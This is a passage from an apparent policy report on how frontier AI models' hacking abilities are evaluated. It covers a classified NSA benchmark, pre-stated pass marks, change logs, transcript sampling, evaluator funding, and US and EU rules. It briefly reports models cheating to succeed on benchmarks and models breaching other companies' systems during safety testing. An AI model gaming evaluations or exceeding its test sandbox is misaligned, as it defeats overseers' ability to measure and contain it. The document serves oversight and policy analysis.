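On 3 August, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The official's quoted statement did not mention the benchmark, so it doesn't show whether the benchmark was ready too. Three people told Axios that the White House went through the framework with companies the next day but did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)).

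In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to the leading developers, but he did not say whether any had handed over an unreleased model (Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026)). A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's voluntary review of GPT-6 Astra a "productive process" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). So the government reviewed at least one major model before its release. Altman's remark doesn't show which tests the government ran, how Astra did or whether the classified benchmark was among them.

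A secret benchmark run by the government would fix some faults. Its tasks would be less likely to leak into training data, the developer wouldn't choose the pass mark, and attackers couldn't use the tasks to improve their own systems. But outsiders couldn't find its mistakes. Readers can allow for the configuration error in Zero Energy only because AISI disclosed it.

Developers may not be able to challenge a mistake either. Under the order, agencies will share assessments with them "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the think tank Abundance Institute, objected that a company can decline to hand over its model but can't opt out of the label. He said the NSA assigns the label using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense (2026)). IAPS, a policy research group, notes that the order doesn't specify which factors will determine whether a model is covered.

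Five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that customers won't know which tests the government ran or what counted as a pass. A company could therefore advertise that the government had tested its model, but buyers would learn almost nothing from the claim.

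The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, though a different one from the developers'. Kosiba said that the agency wants access to "all the models", and a June directive requires national security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. A low threshold would bring more models into the voluntary scheme, giving the agency early access to more of them. Nothing published suggests that this interest has affected the threshold, but outsiders can't check because the threshold isn't public.

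The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related criticism that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models. These centres have secure facilities and don't rely on developers' money. But an extra assessor would take time, and the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

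The programme has two other weaknesses. First, the White House told developers that it would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards are the easiest for users to remove. Second, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework that smaller companies had not seen. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics fear the government may be giving some companies a head start.

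Much of this secrecy is unnecessary. The government could publish the number of tasks, the types of target, the token budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rule without revealing any tasks. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the task files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could later confirm that the tasks had not changed. The government could release the tasks once they were too old to be useful. Private tasks are also spreading to unclassified testing. In July, NIST announced a platform that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

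### Stating the pass mark first

A developer can make its own tests more credible by publishing, before it runs them, what it will conclude from each possible result. It would need to state the pass mark, the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts, and how it will count refusals and cheating. Writing this down takes little effort, and it prevents the developer from seeing a score first and then deciding that it is not worrying.

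Anthropic's switch from ten attempts to one in its tests of AI research ability is the clearest example of the benefit of stating test rules in advance. The earlier commitment did not stop the company from changing the rule, but it let an outside critic notice the change. Without that commitment, one attempt would have looked like an ordinary choice.

The main objection to fixed pass marks is that their meaning changes when solutions leak or the developer replaces tasks. A developer held to an old mark could then make worse decisions than one that used its judgement.

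A one-way rule would avoid some of this problem. Suppose a developer commits to stronger safeguards if a model takes over any of a set of hardened targets at least once in 20 attempts, using a stated budget. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would trigger the rule 88% of the time. If the model failed every time, the developer would still have to explain why it considered the model safe. Making the targets harder could therefore delay the safeguards, but it couldn't clear a model by itself. A leaked solution might trigger the rule by mistake and impose unnecessary safeguards until the developer could show what had happened, but that is usually less harmful than delaying safeguards that are needed.

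The developer should also be free to depart from its rule, as long as it publishes the result under the original rule and its reason for departing. This leaves some room for judgement and lets outsiders see when the developer has used it.

Industry-wide standards would limit each company's freedom to define its own terms. In July, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark that measures what a jailbreak lets an attacker achieve, not just whether one is possible (Axios). OpenAI used its own criteria to judge how serious the jailbreaks for Astra were. A common scale would make such judgements easier to compare, although it will measure the same companies that are designing it.

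### Change logs and double reporting

A *change log* is a dated list of changes and the reasons for them. OpenAI keeps one in its system card for Astra. According to the log, OpenAI updated some alignment tests in September, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and added results on the new versions. Readers of the current card can therefore see that an earlier version had different results.

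A log that starts when the system card comes out leaves out most of the choices that matter, because they come earlier. OpenAI explains many of its changes to the cyber tests in the card, but a developer could still try a test, dislike the result and never mention it. A better log would start before the first run and list every test the developer planned, ran or dropped. Evaluation teams already need such records for their own work, so keeping the log should take little extra effort. An outside body would have to hold a dated copy, because otherwise the developer could edit the log before publishing it.

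When a developer replaces a test, it can report scores on both the old and new versions. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, but the scoring rules probably differed between the two versions, so readers could not tell how much of the drop in Astra's score came from the new tasks. Developers should score both versions the same way and also run an older model on both, which takes some computing and staff time.

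### Sharing the transcripts

A *transcript*, the full record of a run, would show cheating, a refusal or a broken task that the score alone may not show. Anthropic set a good precedent when it gave ExploitBench's makers the complete transcripts of its runs, because it kept control of an unreleased model and outsiders didn't have to take its scores on trust.

A random sample of transcripts would be enough to detect a common problem. In CAISI's audit of its own version of CVE-Bench, 4.8% of the transcripts contained a success due to cheating. A reviewer who read 60 of them at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. On Cybench, where CAISI found a rate of 0.3%, the chance would be about 16%. The reviewer or another outsider has to choose the sample, since a developer could otherwise pick 60 clean transcripts.

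Long tests make this much harder. A typical run on Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than GPT-6 Astra, used 73.1 million tokens, so 12 such runs come to nearly 900 million. Even if much of that is repeated text, people can't read it all. They would have to rely on AI judges and check a small part by hand, as ExploitGym did.

Publishing the transcripts would also be dangerous. They may contain working exploits for flaws that nobody has fixed, and they would put solutions to the tests into the training data of future models. Developers could instead show the transcripts to a few outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the harmless parts once the makers of the affected software had fixed the flaws. The public would then be trusting the reviewers, so it matters whether they can publish their conclusions without the developers' approval.

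### Paying for tests and making time for them

Evaluators that take no payment from developers, such as METR, have one less reason to please them. Irregular sells its services to developers, and its report on Astra thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security (Irregular). The thanks are not evidence of bias, but readers cannot know whether a less generous client would have received an equally frank report, or any published report.

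Public money removes this doubt but can bring political pressure, as the reported pause at CAISI shows. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose the evaluators. An evaluator would then not lose its income by upsetting one company. Independent funding would solve only part of the problem, though, because the evaluator would still need that company to provide the model.

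Evaluators also need sufficient access, including enough time. The American framework allows up to 30 days but does not guarantee that much. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours, so twelve runs of that length would take AISI about three weeks one at a time. An evaluator with only a few days could not complete them unless the developer let it run many copies of the model at once, so any guarantee should cover how much the evaluator can run at once as well as the number of days.

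Mandatory testing would not automatically solve this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to require a CAISI evaluation before every release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A developer could also cause the delay itself by providing slow or partial access, so the time limit should start only when CAISI has working access to the full model.

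### Testing before the model is finished

Testing during training can reveal a danger that a test just before release would reveal too late. If OpenAI had waited until just before launch to test Astra, its staff would have kept using a possibly Critical model under weaker controls for several more weeks.

OpenAI ran those early tests itself. It also promised to work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" to test the model, but a developer that selects its testers can leave out the most demanding ones. The American framework lets developers ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. Politico reported, according to Campus Technology, that the White House also agreed to the companies' request to continue A/B testing (comparing versions of a model) during development without government interference.

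Early outside testing has drawbacks. An unfinished model keeps changing, so a result may be out of date within weeks, and evaluators have to repeat their work. Early testing also puts a model with few safeguards in more places, each of which needs strong isolation. Nolan reports that in August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. If the largest developers have trouble containing their models, small evaluators may have more trouble.

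Apollo Research proposes that evaluators work inside the developer's own secure systems. They would see more but depend even more on the developer's goodwill. Another option is to raise security standards for everyone who runs such tests. In October, American agencies led by the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on securing test environments that also recommends independent testing. The guidance is voluntary, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

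### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they use outside evaluators and how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risks, which include serious cyberattacks by a model acting without human oversight. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but this requirement doesn't cover every change to a test's budget, tasks or scoring. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027.

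Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, in addition to their own testing. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Companies send the detailed results to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

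The European exceptions matter because few evaluators have the skill and secure facilities to test the best models' hacking ability, and a shortage could excuse a company from the commitment to use one. California's law has no such commitment, so a developer could release a model without using an outside evaluator, but it would have to disclose this.
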